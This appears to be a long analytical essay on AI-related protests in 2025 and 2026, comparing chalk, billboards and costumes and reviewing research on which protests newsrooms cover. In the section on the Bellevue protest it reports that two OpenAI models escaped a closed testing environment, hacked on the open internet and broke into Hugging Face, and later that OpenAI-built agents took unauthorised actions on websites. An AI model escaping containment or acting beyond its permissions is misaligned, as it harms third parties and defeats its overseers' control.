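Critics of OpenAI used chalk to create one of their most successful images of 2026. In late February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government cut Anthropic off, and OpenAI quickly signed its own deal.

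Mission Local (2026) reports that chalk messages praising Anthropic's "courage" first appeared outside the company's headquarters on the morning of Friday 27 February. Someone had erased them by the afternoon. That evening, anonymous writers moved on to OpenAI, where they drew American flags and wrote "Show the contract", "History is watching" and pleas not to help the government spy on Americans. Snappr News' *Tech backlash grows as OpenAI faces protest over military AI ties* (2026) dates the first messages at OpenAI to the following evening.

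The writers also appear to have drawn a red line around the building. Both companies had talked about their "red lines", the uses of AI they would refuse to allow, so the drawing turned the dispute's central phrase into something people could photograph. It had excellent action logic for anyone following the news. People who weren't could still read "Show the contract", a clear demand that OpenAI could meet if it chose.

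Staff arriving on Monday found more chalk messages on the pavement. *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*, a CNN story by Gold, opened with three of them, including "Where are your redlines?", and reported that many employees had similar concerns. Most of their complaints were made in private conversations, so the chalk gave Gold a public scene with which to begin the story.

OpenAI announced on the same Monday that it had tightened the contract's language on surveillance. The chalk was at most a minor cause, since employees, outside experts and a growing number of former customers were also criticising the deal that weekend, and Altman had begun answering questions about it online on Saturday.

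The next day, QuitGPT, the group behind the ChatGPT boycott, held a protest at the building. Platformer counted about three dozen people, while Snappr News put the number at 50 to 75. Protesters covered the pavement with chalk messages such as "No killer robots" and, for the employees walking over it, "Quit your job!" Using chalk on a public pavement avoided two problems that Local News Matters (2026) noted: strong winds blew away several of the protesters' signs, and security guards strictly enforced the boundaries of OpenAI's property.

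Chalk is legally safer than most ways of writing on someone else's property, but it still carries some risk. In 1986 an English court upheld the convictions of protesters who had marked the anniversary of Hiroshima by painting human silhouettes on a pavement with water-soluble paint. Rain would have washed the paint away, but the court ruled that it was criminal damage because the council had paid to clean it off. In San Diego, California, prosecutors charged Jeff Olson with 13 counts of vandalism for chalking messages against banks on pavements, but a jury acquitted him in 2013.

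Protesters are more likely to be arrested if they chalk a building instead of the pavement. Two activists from Extinction Rebellion's New York branch sprayed chalk messages, including "Meta Makes Kings", on the windows of Meta's offices, while one poured out water to represent AI's climate footprint. The police arrested both, according to Extinction Rebellion NYC's *The Ethical Collapse of Artificial Intelligence*.

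### Satirical billboards

Renting a billboard avoids most of the legal risk, because the activists pay for the space. In autumn 2025, an anonymous group rented several to advertise a fake company called Replacement.AI. SFist (2025) reports that one appeared in New York's Times Square in late September and that others followed in San Francisco, including two above a bar in the Castro district. One read, "Our AI does your daughter's homework. Reads her bedtime stories. Romances her. Deepfakes her." Its picture showed robot arms reaching out from under a child's bed. Another had a message thanking artists for "donating" their life's work.

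The joke continued on the company's website, which advertised a chatbot for children called HUMBERT, after the paedophile who narrates *Lolita*. The site also quoted a real remark by Altman that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. It ended with a form for writing to elected representatives about unsafe AI development. Gazetteer SF's *So funny we forgot to laugh* found the form a let-down after such an elaborate campaign, but it gave amused or frightened visitors a way to respond.

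Passers-by had to visit the website to find the demand, and some did not realise that the billboard was a joke. Gazetteer SF described a Reddit discussion that began with someone taking it seriously. *Bystanders Horrified by Slightly-Too-Honest AI Billboard* (Landymore) covered the reaction after a photograph spread online. The misunderstanding was reasonable in San Francisco, where the start-up Artisan had put up real billboards telling companies to "Stop Hiring Humans". Artisan's chief executive later admitted that these billboards were deliberate "ragebait" (KQED, 2026).

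Other businesses also used satire. Broke-Ass Stuart (2025), a San Francisco news site, describes a fake "AI parenting" campaign with the slogan "Calibrate your children in real time". Abby Connect, which sells receptionist services, ran it to promote a more humane use of AI. A stranger could therefore see two horrifying advertisements about AI and children and be unable to tell that one came from activists and the other from a company.

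A parody company can sometimes benefit from being mistaken for a real one. Someone who believes the Replacement.AI billboard may be angrier about AI than someone who gets the joke, and Artisan's experience suggests that anger spreads easily. But that person is angry at a company that doesn't exist, and if they find out, they may decide that the activists had to invent a villain, even though real companies supplied much of the material for the parody.

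A photograph of a sign can hide its disclaimer. In summer 2026, a man named Bryant advertised a website on which he personally answered questions as if he were a chatbot. His billboard had the words "powered by AI", with a footnote explaining that AI stood for "average individual". In a picture he posted of the billboard, a tree branch covered part of the footnote, according to Fortune (2026).

### What each method costs

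| | Projection | Pavement chalk | Billboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Tens of thousands of pounds to buy a 20,000-lumen projector; far less to hire or borrow one | A few pounds | Often thousands of dollars a month in a large American city |
| People needed | Two or three, including a photographer | One | Someone to design it and someone to pay |
| Legal risk | Arrest is possible and the law is unsettled | Usually low on a public pavement, higher on a building | Very low, although the owner of the site can refuse the advertisement |
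| Time on display | Minutes to hours | Hours to days, depending on cleaners and rain | Usually weeks |

In San Francisco, protesters who want to rent a billboard about AI have to compete with AI companies for the space. Michigan Public's *Do you understand this billboard?* (2026) describes AI start-ups "flush with venture capital cash" advertising across the city over the past couple of years. A group responding to this week's news would do better with chalk. The chalk messages outside OpenAI appeared within hours of the Pentagon deal, cost almost nothing, and were still useful to a CNN reporter three days later.

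## How newsrooms choose which protests to report

Most protesters need a newsroom to cover an event that it could easily ignore, and newsrooms ignore most protests.

Selection bias in protest news is the tendency of news media to report some kinds of protest and ignore others. *Where Do We Stand with Newspaper Data?* (Ortiz, Myers and colleagues, 2005), a review of the research, distinguishes it from description bias, which concerns how a report portrays a protest that an editor has chosen to cover.

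A list of reported stunts cannot show how likely a stunt is to be reported, because it leaves out the ones newspapers ignored. Suppose newspapers report 20 costumed protests and 10 plain ones in a year. Those totals are possible whether costumed protests are more or less likely to be reported than plain ones. If activists staged 400 costumed protests and 50 plain ones, newspapers reported 5 per cent of the costumed protests and 20 per cent of the plain ones. If activists staged 40 costumed protests and 200 plain ones, newspapers reported 50 per cent of the costumed protests and 5 per cent of the plain ones.

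The protests that newspapers miss are also much smaller than the ones they report. NSPE, an American survey that asked people about protests they had attended, found an average attendance of 61. Over the same period, the average protest reported by four of the country's biggest newspapers had roughly 3,000 people. Anyone who learns about protests from those newspapers will greatly overestimate the size of a typical one.

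To study how newsrooms choose which protests to report, researchers need a list of protests that doesn't come from the news. Police often have one, because many cities require organisers to apply for a permit. Researchers check which of the listed protests made the news, then look for features that raised a protest's chances of being covered.

### Size and timing in Washington

*Images of protest* (McCarthy, McPhail and Smith, 1996) compared police records of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991 with coverage in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and on three national television networks. *Selektionskriterien in der Berichterstattung von Fernsehen und Zeitungen*, a German-language article on the same demonstrations, puts the number at 1,209 in 1982 and 1,856 in 1991. More than half had fewer than 25 participants.

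Ruud Wouters, in *From the Street to the Screen* (2013), summarises earlier research in which the local newspaper covered 6.9 per cent of protests, the national one 3 per cent and television 2.1 per cent. A group that demonstrated in Washington once a week for a year could expect to be on national television about once, and a small group could expect to be on less often.

The two strongest predictors of coverage were the size of the demonstration and whether its subject was already in the news. Researchers call the second an issue attention cycle, in which the media report heavily on anything connected with a subject for a while and then lose interest. In 1991 the subject was the Gulf War, and protests about it were more likely to be covered than other protests. Television coverage seemed to depend more on these cycles in 1991 than in 1982.

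Three of the same researchers later wrote, in a draft of *From Protest to Agenda-Building* (Smith, McCarthy and colleagues, 2001), that a demonstration's size had little bearing on whether the media reported it. That is hard to reconcile with the 1996 article, and studies in other cities have repeatedly found that bigger protests get more coverage. The evidence for attention cycles is weaker. Ortiz and colleagues point out that researchers usually identify a cycle from the same news reports it is supposed to explain, and that its effects vary between issues, places and newspapers.

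### Theatre on Belgian television

Unlike the Washington research, Wouters's study measured theatrical action, and it comes closest to testing whether a visual stunt gets a protest into the news. He took 4,582 protests from Brussels police archives for 2003 to 2010 and looked for them in the main evening bulletins of Belgium's largest Dutch-language public and commercial broadcasters. He found 497 of the protests, or 11 per cent, in the bulletins of at least one broadcaster.

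He counted a protest as symbolic if the police report mentioned theatre or the use of symbols. His examples include Amnesty International supporters in orange overalls acting out torture at Guantánamo, and farmers pouring away milk to protest against low prices. About 9 per cent of the protests qualified. A giant Zuckerberg head or a mock trial would clearly also qualify.

With other features held at their average, a protest of fewer than 26 people had a 4.3 per cent chance of getting on television, and one of more than 5,000 had a 51 per cent chance. A symbolic protest had a 17 per cent chance, 12 percentage points more than one without symbols. A disruptive protest, meaning one with arrests, violence or blocked traffic, had a 21 per cent chance.

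It is safest to treat symbolic action and disruption as about equally useful for getting a protest on television. The figures above slightly favour disruption, but in Wouters's underlying model, symbolic action multiplied the odds of coverage by about 3.7 and disruption by about 3.1. The odds are the chance that a protest gets on television divided by the chance that it doesn't. The difference between the two estimates is well within the margin of error.

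The same model can be used to put an exchange rate on spectacle and numbers. Its coefficient is 1.298 for symbolic action and 0.553 for the natural logarithm of the crowd's size. If a bigger crowd is to raise the odds as much as a symbolic action does, it has to be *m* times as big, where:

0.553 × ln(*m*) = 1.298

*m* = e^(1.298 ÷ 0.553) ≈ 10

A symbolic protest of 30 people had roughly the same chance of getting on Belgian television as an otherwise similar plain protest of 300. This is the best evidence that spectacle can make up for a small turnout, which is very useful for a group the size of Stop AI.

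Symbolic action helps a protest get coverage less as the crowd grows, because a large crowd already makes a picture. Wouters found that size and symbolism partly substituted for each other, and his estimate implies that symbolic action improved the odds of coverage for a crowd of 1,000 by a little under half as much as for a crowd of 25.

Among the protests that got on television, larger and more disruptive ones were more likely to feature in the headlines at the start of the programme, and they got more airtime. Symbolism helped protests get into the bulletin, but symbolic protests then did no better than others on either measure. The estimate for headlines is too imprecise, however, to rule out a modest effect in either direction. Wouters speculates that journalists feel tricked into covering a staged event and take revenge by keeping it short. A simpler explanation is that a costume merits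 a few seconds of film but does not make the story more important.

Theatre also multiplied the odds of coverage by more at the commercial station (about 4.3) than at the public broadcaster (2.6), which covered more protests overall.

The tenfold exchange rate may not reflect the effect of costumes and props alone, because they were not assigned to protests at random. Groups that think of a good prop may also be better at writing press releases and ringing reporters, and Wouters could adjust only for the broad type of organisation. He describes a case from a 1987 book on journalism in which opponents of nuclear weapons brought a coffin, stencilled doves on the wall of a weapons plant and tried to throw red paint at it. They had also picked a slow news day in summer, sent out a press release and phoned television stations to promise some kind of violence. One station had three crews there,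 and the phone calls probably did more than the coffin to attract coverage.

The study is also about Belgian television before smartphones were everywhere. Wouters himself left open whether theatre works as well in print.

### Local newspapers prefer groups they know

A single protest may get coverage by luck, but a group that wants to influence a debate needs it repeatedly. Andrews and Caren (2010), in *Making the News*, studied organisations rather than events. They surveyed 187 local environmental groups in North Carolina and searched 11 of the state's daily newspapers from 2004 and 2005 for articles mentioning them. The 2,095 articles they found were very unevenly distributed, and 41 per cent of the groups appeared in none.

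Each group's media attention score counted an article for more if, for example, it was on the front page or had a photograph. Groups that had taken part in a demonstration in the year before the survey scored about 2.7 times as high as similar groups that had not. However, the groups that scored highest also had paid staff and many members. Groups with 400 to 3,199 members scored roughly ten times as high as groups with fewer than 30, though that estimate is very imprecise.

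More confrontational groups got less coverage. Each additional point on a five-point scale of confrontational strategy went with a coverage score about 38 per cent lower. The scale measured a group's general approach, including its use of lawsuits and boycotts and its lack of interest in looking moderate, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the Belgian finding that disruption gets protests on television. A blockade could easily make the evening news even if journalists ignored the group behind it for the rest of the year. That possibility is a greater concern for Stop AI than for PauseAI, whose members email their MPs and whose press office sends out releases.

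Groups that reported more newspaper coverage in the year before the survey also got more in 2004 and 2005. Andrews and Caren conclude that much of the attention a group gets comes from its reputation rather than from its choices about a particular event. They didn't measure costumes, and the local environmental groups they studied are more established than most AI groups. Even so, their results suggest that knowing reporters may do more for a group's coverage over two years than using props.

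### Who reported the AI protests

AI protests in 2025 and 2026 ranged from people holding signs to robots taking the place of human protesters. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported a plain gathering of about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI on 20 October 2026, while TechSpot's *In a bizarre twist, robots protest in Poland* (2026) described about 30 robots in Warsaw. PauseAI's rally of 21 November relied on its crowd and placards, one of which called AI the dumbest way to die, according to *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026) from Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı.

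| Protest | Headcount and its source | Visual element | Some outlets that reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025, Google DeepMind, London | Dozens | Mock trial | Islington Tribune, Business Insider |
| 28 February 2026, King's Cross, London | More than 300 (PauseAI); 500 over the day (Pull the Plug) | Home-made signs, one worn over the head | Transformer |
| 3 March 2026, OpenAI, San Francisco | About three dozen (Platformer); 50 to 75 (Snappr News) | Chalk on the pavement | Platformer, Snappr News, Local News Matters |
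| 11 July 2026, San Francisco march | Estimates from over 100 to about 400 | Robot, brass band, dinosaur costume | Accounts by Sloan and Hunter |
| 7 September 2026, Warsaw | About 30 robots (TechSpot) | The robots | AFP, The Straits Times, Al Jazeera English, TechSpot |
| 17 September 2026, Dreamforce conference, San Francisco | About two dozen | None | KTVU |
| 20 October 2026, OpenAI, San Francisco | About two dozen (KQED) | Signs only | KQED |
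| 21 November 2026, London | Around 1,000 (Mills); "hundreds" (Anadolu Ajansı) | Placards | Anadolu Ajansı, Auton AI News |
| 5 December 2026, London | Hundreds (Mills) | Giant heads of Musk and Zuckerberg | Auton AI News, Gulte Telugu |

Like the imaginary press cuttings, the table includes only protests that made the news, so it can't show what proportion of costumed or plain AI protests got coverage. But the Dreamforce and October protests had neither a crowd nor a spectacle and still attracted a television station and a public broadcaster, so a costume isn't necessary for coverage.

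Estimates of the size of the July march differ by a factor of about four, though both the lowest and the highest may be honest. People join a march late and leave early, so a count at the first office can differ a lot from a count at the last. Someone near the front may also mistake the densest part of the crowd for a typical part. But people often have a reason to prefer a higher or lower number. Organisers want a high one, and American newspapers that supported the Vietnam War tended to print lower estimates of anti-war crowds than newspapers that opposed it.

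The disagreement over crowd size makes it harder to tell how much the robot and the band contributed to the coverage. In Wouters's model, a crowd four times as big has slightly more than double the odds of getting on television. The robot therefore seems to have helped more if only 100 people marched in July than if 400 did, because the size of the larger crowd can explain more of the coverage.

The two most recent London marches are a more natural comparison. Both headed from the BBC to Downing Street, on Saturdays two weeks apart. PauseAI had the larger crowd and carried plain placards, while Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug had the smaller crowd and the heads. Each march got some coverage abroad, the first from a Turkish news agency and the second from a Telugu-language website. The heads may have partly made up for the smaller crowd, or foreign outlets may simply have been interested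 in AI protests that month. Extinction Rebellion was also much better known than PauseAI, so its name may have attracted reporters even without the heads.

On the same day as the protest with the heads, PauseAI's Swedish branch brought several hundred people to Medborgarplatsen, a central square in Stockholm. *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026), published by the Swedish technology site Techkoll, led with the size of the crowd and its demand for a pause. Techkoll illustrated the story with a photograph of the square taken in 2024, which could not show any costumes or props from the protest. The article was an AI-written summary of another outlet's report, and a newsroom that works from text in this way has little use for a visual stunt.

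### Costumes when AI is already in the news

In late 2026, newsrooms were already reporting on AI every day, and a protest gave them a local scene and somebody to quote. Anti-war protesters had the same advantage in 1991. In San Francisco, the AI companies were also local employers, which fits the preference for local economic stories that Andrews and Caren found in North Carolina.

The October protest outside OpenAI shows that a small group can have many advantages in getting coverage without costumes. It was part of a walkout in 50 American cities and on college campuses, so KQED could use two dozen people to tell a national story. The organiser, a non-profit called Irreplaceable, had launched only in August, but its founders included climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions, who know how to deal with reporters. KQED had also covered protests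 at OpenAI before. It sent a photographer to this one and published ordinary pictures of people speaking at a rally.

A costume probably adds least when a local station was going to send somebody anyway, and the Belgian results give little reason to expect a longer report. PauseAI's members could reasonably skip the robot costume and spend the money on train fares for more protesters.

A costume could still help when several groups protest about AI at once. News programmes have limited time, and Ortiz and colleagues report that a smaller share of events gets coverage when there are many to choose from. Interest in AI may lead an editor to want one protest story that day, and the editor may choose the protest where someone is wearing a giant head. The costume would then help that group without increasing the total coverage of AI protests.

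The other is distance, since news media strongly prefer nearby events. One study that Ortiz and colleagues cite found that *The New York Times* was 30 times more likely to report a civil disorder in New York City than one elsewhere. Editors in Singapore or Doha had little reason to care about a small protest outside a Polish ministry, yet the Warsaw robots appeared in *The Straits Times*, and Al Jazeera English posted a video of them. The two dozen people outside OpenAI made the local news, even though the company is world-famous. The comparison is imperfect because an international news agency covered Warsaw, and its subscribers could easily pick up the story. But the agency's editors had to choose the story first, and without the robots there would have been almost nothing to see.

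Some of the coverage of the Warsaw protest was unflattering, which a count of outlets does not show. TechSpot filed the protest under "WTF?!" and spent part of its article on how little the robots did. Still, the article was generous for a protest with hardly any protesters, since it also gave Kulis space to explain his fears about jobs and listed examples of humanoid robots in factories.

### Does the novelty wear off?

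The robots were news because few people had seen robots protest. TechSpot's headline called it a "bizarre twist". If Democratism returns next year with the same 30 machines, editors will already have run that picture, and the obvious response is to bring more robots or better ones. Smith and colleagues write in their draft that a movement needs a steady supply of appealing images to keep the media interested, so activists escalate their tactics to create something "new". They explain that protesters need novelty because editors want a reason to report a problem today, and a long-running problem is no more urgent than it was yesterday.

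The use of robots at protests has become more elaborate. In 2013, one robot handing out leaflets was enough to attract press photographers, while a protest in Warsaw in 2026 had about 30 robots. That fits the idea of escalation, but robots also became much cheaper and more capable over those years, so the organisers may have just used what was available.

There is some evidence against a rapid decline. Wouters's estimate is an average over 410 symbolic actions in eight years in Brussels, which had a protest on three days out of four. Journalists there must have seen many people in costumes. If they had tired of theatre in general, the average advantage should have been small, but it was large. However, Wouters did not test whether the advantage shrank over time or whether a group did worse when it repeated itself. The activists may have kept the journalists' interest by changing the costumes.

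So particular props probably lose news value faster than theatre in general does. Oxfam's giant heads have lasted unusually well, perhaps because world leaders change and each summit provides new targets and many photographers with little else to shoot. Musk and Zuckerberg are likely to be famous for a long time, so Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug can't count on the same turnover. The groups could instead use the heads at a new event, such as a court case or a vote on a data centre, which would give editors a reason to run a familiar picture.

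A growing crowd is another way to offer something new. PauseAI presented its February 2026 march in London as the largest protest ever held specifically about AI, and Joseph Miller told the press that every protest it held was bigger than the last. In November, with about three times as many people, the group could make a similar claim without a new prop. This approach also works only for a limited time. The first march that draws fewer people than the one before gives reporters a story about a movement in decline, and a group that has promoted itself on its numbers will find it hard to draw attention away from that story with a costume.

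## Ridicule and alarm in the coverage

Costumes and props make it easier for reporters to portray protesters as silly or dangerous. AI protesters got both kinds of coverage in the summer of 2026.

### "Happy Rogue Day" in Bellevue

That July, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed testing environment and spent four days hacking on the open internet. They took some 17,600 actions and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In early August, Iowa's Republican attorney general led a coalition of 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI, according to her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

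On a Friday later that month, protesters with balloons and whistles gathered at the building in Bellevue, near Seattle, that houses OpenAI's largest office outside San Francisco. Some wore hot pink vests, played rogue "AI agents" and danced into the lobby singing "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". The local technology site GeekWire compared them to a community acting troupe. Someone on X thought the event was possibly "the most unserious protest of all time", and the *New York Post* called it "cringeworthy".

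GeekWire considered the national coverage a win in itself because it drew attention to the protesters' concerns. But it was a win only if readers learned what those concerns were, and the performance made this difficult. It was quite a clever way to depict the hack, since nobody can photograph software going where it shouldn't, and people in bright vests wandering into an office lobby are a reasonable substitute. But people had to know about the hack already to get the joke, and the joke didn't convey what the protesters were demanding.

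The Bellevue protest was part of a campaign called "Dump Big Tech", which held actions in more than 20 states that month. Common Dreams reports that the campaign was addressing elected officials, and quotes a campaign leader on data centres, lost jobs, pollution and the money that technology billionaires spend on politics. Those issues are separate from escaped models, and the mismatch probably arose because the protest had a mix of organisers, including QuitGPT and the Oil & Gas Action Network.

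GeekWire's report was friendlier than the *Post*'s adjective, but it had the same problem. One of its nine paragraphs explained the hack, while two described OpenAI's office and the city's efforts to attract AI companies. A careful reader could understand the song from the report, which listed the protesters' worries as data centres, energy use and an uncontrolled AI race, but it did not mention anything specific that they wanted OpenAI or a politician to do.

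Troublemakers, another of the Bellevue organisers, interrupted the opening panel of Seattle AI Week several times in October. Bishop (2026) put the group's complaint in the headline, *AI optimism meets data center backlash as protesters disrupt Seattle AI Week*. The interruptions were ruder than the singing but had better action logic, because the panellists were arguing that Washington State needed to do more to compete in AI, which made it obvious what the protesters were against.

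### The protest paradigm

Researchers use the term "protest paradigm" for coverage that dwells on protesters' looks and behaviour and neglects their argument. Joseph Chan and Chin-Chuan Lee introduced the idea in a 1984 study of Hong Kong newspapers. The sociologist Todd Gitlin, a former student activist, had already described much of the pattern in *The Whole World Is Watching* (1980), his book about coverage of the American student movement against the Vietnam War. He found that journalists made light of the activists' dress, age and language, and played down the size of their crowds.

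To measure the pattern, researchers take a sample of news reports and record the same details about each one, such as whether it describes the protesters' appearance, quotes officials more than protesters, or explains the grievance. They can then compare coverage across protests or newspapers.

Such studies have found that the treatment of protesters can vary with their tactics, their cause and the outlet's politics. Michael Boyle, Douglas McLeod and Cory Armstrong (2012) compared protest stories from American and foreign newspapers and found that a group's tactics affected its coverage more than its goals did, with more extreme tactics getting more critical reports. Danielle Kilgo and Summer Harlow (2019) found that Texas newspapers gave the Women's March and protests against Donald Trump room to explain their grievances, but more often portrayed protests about racism against Black people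 as threatening. David Weaver and Joshua Scacco (2013) studied cable news about the Tea Party, a conservative movement, and found that the left-leaning channel MSNBC marginalised it the most.

Experimental evidence also suggests that the slant affects viewers. McLeod and Benjamin Detenber (1999) showed people one of three television reports about the same anarchist protest, which differed in how much they favoured the authorities. Viewers of the more slanted reports were more critical of the protesters, less critical of the police, and less likely to think the protest had been effective. The study mostly measured support for the protesters, so it does not show whether a mocking report about pink vests would make viewers less worried about AI.

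The *Post*'s report on a march in San Francisco on 17 September 2026 only partly followed the pattern. The passage that Eastman quotes called the crowd small and contrasted the few dozen marchers with the more than 40,000 people at Dreamforce, a technology conference next to Anthropic's offices. This comparison belittles the march without telling readers much, since people go to a trade conference for work. But the same passage reported the marchers' demand that San Francisco declare an emergency over AI, and mentioned "creepy incidents involving rogue agents", which were the subject of the Bellevue song. The newspaper evidently thought these incidents deserved some concern.

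A small protest can get much more neutral coverage. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's headquarters in October, and KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) put their demand at the start of its headline and reported in its summary that they wanted Congress to regulate AI more thoughtfully. It may have helped that the protesters had only signs, but KQED is also a public broadcaster that doesn't usually mock activists.

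Platformer offers some evidence that the outlet affects coverage of a costumed protester more than the costume does. Its reporter interviewed a man dressed as a robot at the protest outside OpenAI in March 2026 and called him "the robot" throughout. The reporter also let him explain what he feared about mass surveillance and about weapons that could "kill with no conscience, and no human in the loop". The man had worked in the technology industry and thought OpenAI's military contract betrayed its ideals. The costume made the passage funny, but the reporter still included his argument. It helped that he had one ready and that the reporter was writing at length, since a tabloid caption would have had little room for his argument.

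### T-shirts as evidence

Hostile writers can use a prop to question whether a protest is genuine. In a piece about a "manufactured" panic, published on Legal Insurrection on 21 September 2026, Eastman grouped the San Francisco march with the Bellevue singers and the Warsaw robots, and put the word "protests" in quotation marks. HotAir, another conservative site, ran an excerpt five days later.

The events had little in common beyond AI. Climate groups and a consumer boycott were behind the Bellevue event, and a robotics executive was behind the one in Warsaw. Eastman cited the San Francisco marchers' "carefully curated message and custom t-shirts" as evidence that they were not a grassroots movement. But a small group can easily agree on a message, and a printer will make two dozen T-shirts for a few hundred dollars. If the marchers had each brought a different complaint, a hostile writer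 could have called them incoherent.

Leaving the costumes at home may not protect protesters from ridicule. The San Francisco marchers had no giant heads or robots, but Eastman mocked their T-shirts.

It is fairer to ask about money. According to Goldman, PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. This shows that a funder agrees with PauseAI, not that its volunteers are pretending. Payments to individual protesters would be more relevant. In *College Kids Paid To Protest OpenAI's Sam Altman*, Stoll (2026) alleged such payments for a protest in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and quoted the offer "Get paid to protest Sam Altman at UNC". An offer like that is better evidence of pretence than a T-shirt, although people can be paid to campaign for something they believe in.

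Eastman also treated the alarm as another mass hysteria promoted by the left, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint from Iowa's attorney general. The alarm gained further support that month when independent researchers identified more websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions, as Fortune (2026) reported. This evidence didn't depend on what protesters wore, and coverage that concentrates on their T-shirts can leave it out.

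### How humour affects an argument

Even a reader who enjoys the joke may not take the message seriously. In *All Joking Aside* (2007), Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne tested this by having students read comedians' material on social issues. When students found the material funnier, they liked the comedian more, paid closer attention and argued back less in their heads, all of which should help to persuade them. But they were also more likely to discount the message as a joke that wasn't supposed to change their opinion.

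Nabi and colleagues also found some evidence of a delayed or "sleeper" effect, in which people may remember the point of a joke after forgetting that they had dismissed it. Most people will probably forget the protest as well, but if the effect occurs, a survey taken on the day of a funny protest could underestimate its influence.

Later work supports parts of this account. Dannagal Young (2008) found that people examined political claims less critically when the claims came as late-night television jokes. Nathan Walter and colleagues (2018) combined 89 studies of humour and persuasion and found a small average benefit. The correlation was about 0.13, which means humour accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in how persuaded people were. An effect this small will not make up for a weak argument, but it gives no reason to think that jokes usually backfire.

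The effect may depend on what the protesters want people to do. Chris Skurka and colleagues (2018) showed young adults a humorous or a frightening video about climate change. Both could make them more willing to take part in activism, but only the frightening one made climate change seem riskier. Humor would therefore suit QuitGPT, which mainly needs people to cancel a subscription and tell their friends. It would suit PauseAI less, because someone who doesn't think AI is dangerous has no reason to want a pause.

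These experiments also presented the joke itself, whereas most people who heard about Bellevue got a short description from someone who hadn't found it funny. They could easily decide that the protesters were not serious without the enjoyment that made Nabi's students like the comedian. A singer could have reduced that risk by turning to the nearest camera and explaining the 17,600 hacking actions. The man in the robot costume did something similar, and his interviewer wrote it down.

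### Frogs, chickens and unicorns

Tactical frivolity works best against an opponent who says that the protesters are dangerous. In the autumn of 2025, Trump described Portland, Oregon, as "war ravaged" and ordered troops there in response to protests at an immigration building. In early October a federal officer sprayed a chemical irritant into the air vent of a protester's inflatable frog costume, and the video spread widely. The costume had nothing to do with immigration, but viewers could see armed officers confronting someone dressed as a frog and judge which side looked dangerous.

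Inflatable animals then appeared at the "No Kings" marches against Trump on 18 October. Scott Rohrbach, an optical engineer at NASA, wore a unicorn costume to the one in Washington. In Michigan Public's *A frog, a lobster and a unicorn* (2025), he said he wanted to counter the Republican claim that protesters like him were hate-filled radicals who disliked America. This is tactical frivolity almost exactly as activists define it, because he answered a specific accusation with a costume that made it hard to see him as hate-filled.

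KQED (2025) found people dressed as raccoons and frogs in Oakland, along with a man in a chicken suit. Its reporters mentioned the suit in four words and then quoted him saying he was a veteran who stood for the Constitution. In nearby San Pablo, they photographed someone in a unicorn costume with a sign reading "Antifa", the name of the loose anti-fascist movement that Trump blames for political violence. The costume turned what would otherwise have looked like a confession into a joke about the accusation.

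The Oakland organisers put their crowd at more than 10,000. In a crowd that size, a person in a chicken costume is a colourful detail in a story about a mass movement, and reporters can interview thousands of plainly dressed people instead. In Bellevue there was little to see besides the pink vests. A small AI group that borrows an animal costume from No Kings therefore runs a greater risk of ridicule, although it also needs the attention more.

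AI groups have less to gain from the other half of the tactic, making the opponent look heavy-handed, because technology companies can usually wait until the dancers leave. Frivolity can still help protesters look harmless, and they have had good reason to want that since late 2025.

### When a grim prop looks like a threat

Just before 11 a.m. on 21 November 2025, San Francisco police received a call about a man who was allegedly threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices. The company told its employees to stay inside and, WIRED reported, to take off their badges when they left and avoid clothes with its logo. The suspect was Sam Kirchner, the co-founder of Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to its funds, and had made statements renouncing non-violence. It said it had expelled him and alerted the police and the AI companies. The police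 warned that he might be armed, according to Techdirt, and he was still missing in April.

WIRED's story cited a Stop AI press release from the previous year in which the suspect said he would find "life not worth living" if AI took over scientific discovery and people's jobs. In 2024, a reader could have taken that as a dramatic statement about purpose. After the lockdown, it looked like a warning sign, and anything else a protest group had said or held up for the cameras could be reinterpreted in the same way.

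On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home. He also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building, Goldman reports. PauseAI and Stop AI said he was not a member of either group, but he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. In one, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration at the time, and reporters began asking her about the attack when she landed.

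After these events, a grim prop outside an AI company could be mistaken for a threat. On 16 July 2026, protesters from Tesla Takedown and Stop the Money Pipeline laid body bags in front of OpenAI's headquarters to object to the company's work with the Department of Defense. Their banner listed children who had died when an American bomb hit a school in Iran. Dellinger (2026) explained the protest and told readers that the bags were not a threat. But the headline was "Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ as Execs Increasingly Fear for Their Lives", and the article began with executives' anxiety about the public backlash against AI.

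The bags were meant to represent the children, as the banner made clear to people on the pavement. But anyone who read only the headline could have thought they were meant for the staff, particularly since newspapers use "found" when the police discover something. Ridicule over a pink vest would have been better for the protesters than that misunderstanding, because it wouldn't have left employees needing reassurance.

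PauseAI US tries to prevent this kind of mistake by checking the signs at its protests. In a statement after the lockdown, it said that organisers sometimes turn away signs with words or pictures that could suggest violence, such as blood. They also ban exaggerated or figurative language that could sound like a threat. One volunteer makes sure that the protesters don't block the pavement.

The rule is sensible for a small group, because a photographer needs only one bloody sign to get a picture that misrepresents everyone else. But PauseAI believes that AI could kill everybody, and the rule restricts its American members' use of blood, one of the most familiar ways to depict death. They can write that they don't want to die, but they have to be careful about showing death. That may be one reason AI protesters so rarely depict the victims they are worried about.

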